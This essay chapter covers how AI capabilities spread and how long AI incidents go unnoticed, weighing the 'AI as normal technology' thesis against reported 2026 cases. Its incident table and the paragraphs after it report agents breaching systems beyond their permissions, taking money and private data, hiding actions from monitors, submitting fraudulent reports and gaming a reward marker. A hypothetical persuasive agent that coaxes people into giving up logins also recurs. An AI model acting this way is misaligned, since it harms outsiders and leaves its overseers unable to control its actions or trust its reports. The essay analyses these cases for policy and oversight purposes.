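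## How quickly capability spreads and problems are noticed

An AI company's staff may see a new ability months before the public does, and people may take years to start depending on it. Sarma and colleagues separate three dates: when a system with the ability first exists (usually inside the company that made it), when widely used products include it, and when it measurably changes the economy or national security. They point out that a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

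For the small persuader, the first date is when some model can persuade a stranger to hand over a login. The second is when a program using that model starts writing to strangers, and the third is when forty thousand readers would be upset to lose the program. People have all the time between the first and third dates to respond only if somebody notices when the model gains that ability.

### Fast and slow adoption

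ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. About 1.2 billion people now use it each week, more than twice as many as in April 2025. Bengio and colleagues find that AI has spread faster than the personal computer did, though unevenly. More than half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably less than 10 per cent does in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

American firms are adopting AI more slowly. On one question in a Census Bureau survey, the share using it rose from about 18 per cent in November 2025 to 22 per cent in July 2026, according to *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026). At that pace, about half a percentage point a month, half of firms would be using AI in a little under five years.

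Neither figure measures how much people depend on AI. A weekly user of ChatGPT might ask it for a recipe every Sunday or consult it before every decision. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

### The case for slow effects

That comparison comes from the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, even if its abilities improve very quickly, because new methods have to become products, people have to adopt them, and organisations have to change to get much out of them. In slides for a talk on the essay, Narayanan illustrates these stages with language models as the method, an AI code editor as the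 product, and people using it to make simple apps as the early adopters. The last stage might be software personalised for everyone.

One cause of delay is that important jobs need reliable tools. Epic, a medical software company, made a program to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is a good clue that a patient has sepsis but doesn't help a doctor who hasn't noticed it yet.

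The need for safety also slows learning from experience. AlphaZero could lose millions of games of chess without hurting anybody. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better cars can drive in harder conditions and collect better data. But each round has to be safe enough to try on a road, and the process has taken more than two decades.

Liability gives people another reason to be careful. Doctors can lose a malpractice case if they follow bad advice from a chatbot. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) cites a survey in which about 12 per cent of American doctors said in 2024 that they asked chatbots for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 per cent the year before. Companies can also lose their permission to operate. The driverless-car company Cruise fell behind its rival Waymo largely because regulators revoked Cruise's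 licence.

Even a safe and useful technology may require organisations to change how they work. Factory owners gained little at first from electric motors. They had to rearrange their buildings around production lines and train workers differently, and the gains hardly showed up in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station.

Sarma and colleagues doubt that AI will repeat those delays exactly, because companies can distribute software almost instantly and a capable system might help people adopt it. The essay *AI is not normal technology* objects that AI could differ from earlier technologies even if its effects arrive gradually at first. This is a fair point, since the small persuader's growth would also start slowly.

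Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest for hospitals, banks and factories, which have to answer for their mistakes. A small persuasive agent doesn't need institutions to change how they work, and malpractice law doesn't apply to it. But institutions can limit what the agent gains from the people it persuades. Under the security principle of "least privilege", each employee can access only the systems their job requires, so the agent can reach fewer systems through one employee's login.

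Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI won't be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. AI has outperformed debaters and canvassers at persuasion, but this doesn't refute the prediction, because the people it persuaded could lose at most a pound.

### One update to a system in daily use

The slow-adoption argument doesn't cover people who already use the system. OpenAI can change ChatGPT's model overnight, as it did with the GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. Someone who asks ChatGPT every morning what to think about the news could then get different answers without changing their habits.

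Narayanan and Kapoor's guide contains good evidence for this, although they use it to make a different point. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1 per cent of users were using them on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor present this as proof that deployment isn't the same as diffusion, because making something available doesn't mean people will use it. Use of the thinking models then rose sharply when OpenAI released GPT-5, which switched between models automatically so that users no longer had to choose.

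At ChatGPT's size, a rare effect can still reach many people. If an update persuaded one user in 100,000 to do something dangerous, it would affect 12,000 people. A trial on 10,000 users would have less than a 10 per cent chance of including one of them.

A company can also undo an update quickly, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Central control can therefore stop a problem as well as spread it, provided that somebody at the company notices the problem and wants to stop it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept, as an exception to their thesis, that an AI agent in control of almost every consumer device could cause catastrophic data loss, and they consider such a concentration of power a bigger problem than the accident itself. They also think their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

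### How long people took to notice in 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's risks to come mainly from its use, not its development. The incidents of 2026 count against this. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic all acknowledged that their models had entered real computer systems without permission during research or security tests, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* (2026). The affected organisations had not adopted these models. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that connecting an agent to the internet is a kind of use, and that ordinary controls would have prevented much of the harm. Even so, the agents affected outsiders before the companies had offered them as finished products.

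| Incident | When it happened | When people learned of it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models breached three organisations | From April | Anthropic disclosed it on 30 July | Up to four months |
| OpenAI's agents entered an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | The government heard on 10 September | 12 weeks |
| An OpenAI model spent cryptocurrency from a stranger's wallet | 26 June | OpenAI found it in September | Two to three months |
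| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models | 8 to 13 July | Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI linked it to its agents on 20 July | 12 days from start to attribution |
| An OpenAI research model gained limited internet access | 20 September | OpenAI reported it by 25 September | Five days at most |
| An OpenAI model that was checking others' work tried to upload fraudulent reports | 6 October | OpenAI listed it by mid-October | About ten days at most |

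The date of Anthropic's disclosure comes from Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The cryptocurrency case and the 6 October case come from Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* (2026) ("OpenAI reports four incidents with AI agents").

Hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face, which announced the breach before OpenAI knew whose agents they were. Quieter incidents took far longer to come to light. By mid-October, OpenAI's public list had 19 entries, most of them for incidents in May or June that the company found or published months later. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated two of the four cases it added that month "critical". In one of the two, a model downloaded 147,451 rows from an organisation's private tables and didn't tell its evaluators.

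Some effects may be impossible to trace. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, found that OpenAI's agents had made unauthorised test edits that readers never saw, and millions of automated requests that may have contributed to an outage in May. Infostart's *A Wikipédiát is megfúrták az OpenAI elszabadult ügynökei* (2026) ("OpenAI's runaway agents got into Wikipedia too") reported this only in October. Agents also copied to outside websites 53 images that people had uploaded to ChatGPT. OpenAI couldn't notify those people because it had removed the details linking the images to accounts, according to Sözcü's *Kullanıcıların ChatGPT'ye yüklediği fotoğraflar ortalığa saçıldı* ("Photos that users uploaded to ChatGPT were scattered about").

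These delays matter more when an agent's support grows quickly. In the earlier example, the small persuader's support grew by 40 per cent a month. At that rate, it would grow by about 14 per cent in the 12 days that OpenAI took to link the Hugging Face attack to its agents, and 2.5-fold in the 12 weeks before Australia's government heard about the Medicare portal. If ten times as many people joined, support would double in 12 days and grow about 130-fold in 12 weeks.

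### What the list leaves out

The true delays may be longer than those in the table, because it leaves out incidents that nobody has found yet. The two most recent cases were found within about ten days. OpenAI may have become better at looking, but a list published in mid-October can't include an incident from early October that will take three months to find.

IANS's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI is searching about 50 petabytes of records, equivalent to 50 billion one-megabyte books. The company says the search could take months and that the Hugging Face case is the most severe it has found so far.

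Two separate searches could give a rough estimate of how many incidents remain undiscovered. Suppose one team finds 20 incidents, another finds 15, and ten are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's incidents. If it also found half of all incidents, there are about 30 in total. The teams found 25 between them, so about five remain undiscovered. The total would be higher if both teams tend to miss the same well-hidden cases.

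Missed incidents can also make later ones more likely. In a case involving hospital data, another AI model marked the agent's work but didn't consistently flag the unauthorised behaviour. Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher quoted by Financiarul, suspects that training has rewarded OpenAI's agents for cheating that the marker missed. Suppose honest work earns the reward 40 per cent of the time, while cheating always earns it unless the marker notices. Training then favours cheating if the marker misses more than 40 per cent of it.

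### Pauses and withheld releases

In response to the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks in August on models meant for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In September it began a new process for reporting safety problems, which Fried and Sabin (2026) describe in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*.

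OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after the incident of 20 September. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October with internet access blocked, though OpenAI announced this only on 23 October. By then, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

These pauses were short compared with the pace of AI progress. Epoch's index had earlier been rising by about 14 points a year, and at that rate, stopping all progress for two weeks would reduce that gain by roughly half a point. The pauses gave engineers time to repair their defences but gave governments and the public very little time to adapt.

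OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. In internal tests, the model didn't reliably stay within the limits set for it, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. This is the best example of a warning that came before a model's public release. The warning depended on the model misbehaving during the tests, though, and Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

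OpenAI released the existing GPT-6 Astra in stages, starting with a limited set of organisations on 3 September and later giving paying ChatGPT users a version that refuses advanced hacking requests. Staged access can reveal rare problems if someone is looking for them. A first stage with 1 per cent of ChatGPT's users would include 12 million people, so a problem that affects one in 100,000 would affect about 120 of them. But staged access doesn't help with the kind of incident in the table, which can happen before the first stage begins.

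### Whether warnings come first

People who expect gradual progress often argue that weaker systems will cause small accidents before stronger ones can cause large ones. The events of 2026 partly support this argument. Agents did limited damage, companies changed their practices, and OpenAI withheld a model it could have sold. Similarly, trading rules became stricter after the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden market fall in which automated trading probably played a part.

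But a small accident is a useful warning only if somebody notices it before the next one. OpenAI has conceded that signs in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack could have prompted an earlier response. Its agents had also entered the Medicare portal and spent a stranger's cryptocurrency in June. Australia's government learned about the Medicare incident in September, the same month that OpenAI found the cryptocurrency spending, so neither could serve as a warning in July.

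Finding a problem also doesn't mean it will be fixed quickly. While testing its defences, OpenAI discovered a security flaw in Brotli, a tool that many websites use to compress data. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying mistake in their source code in February, before anyone knew it was dangerous, but they didn't release a new version at the time. People can also be as slow to install defences as they are to adopt anything else.

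On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since fixed all the weaknesses that affected the safeguards it was using, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified this.

The small persuader would probably be harder to notice than the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because a company can tell that someone has broken into its servers, but a reader who trusts a program has no reason to report it. OpenAI could search its records afterwards, but the persuader's programmer may not have kept any. A platform might spot the program because it writes to so many people, but could easily mistake the messages for ordinary advertising.
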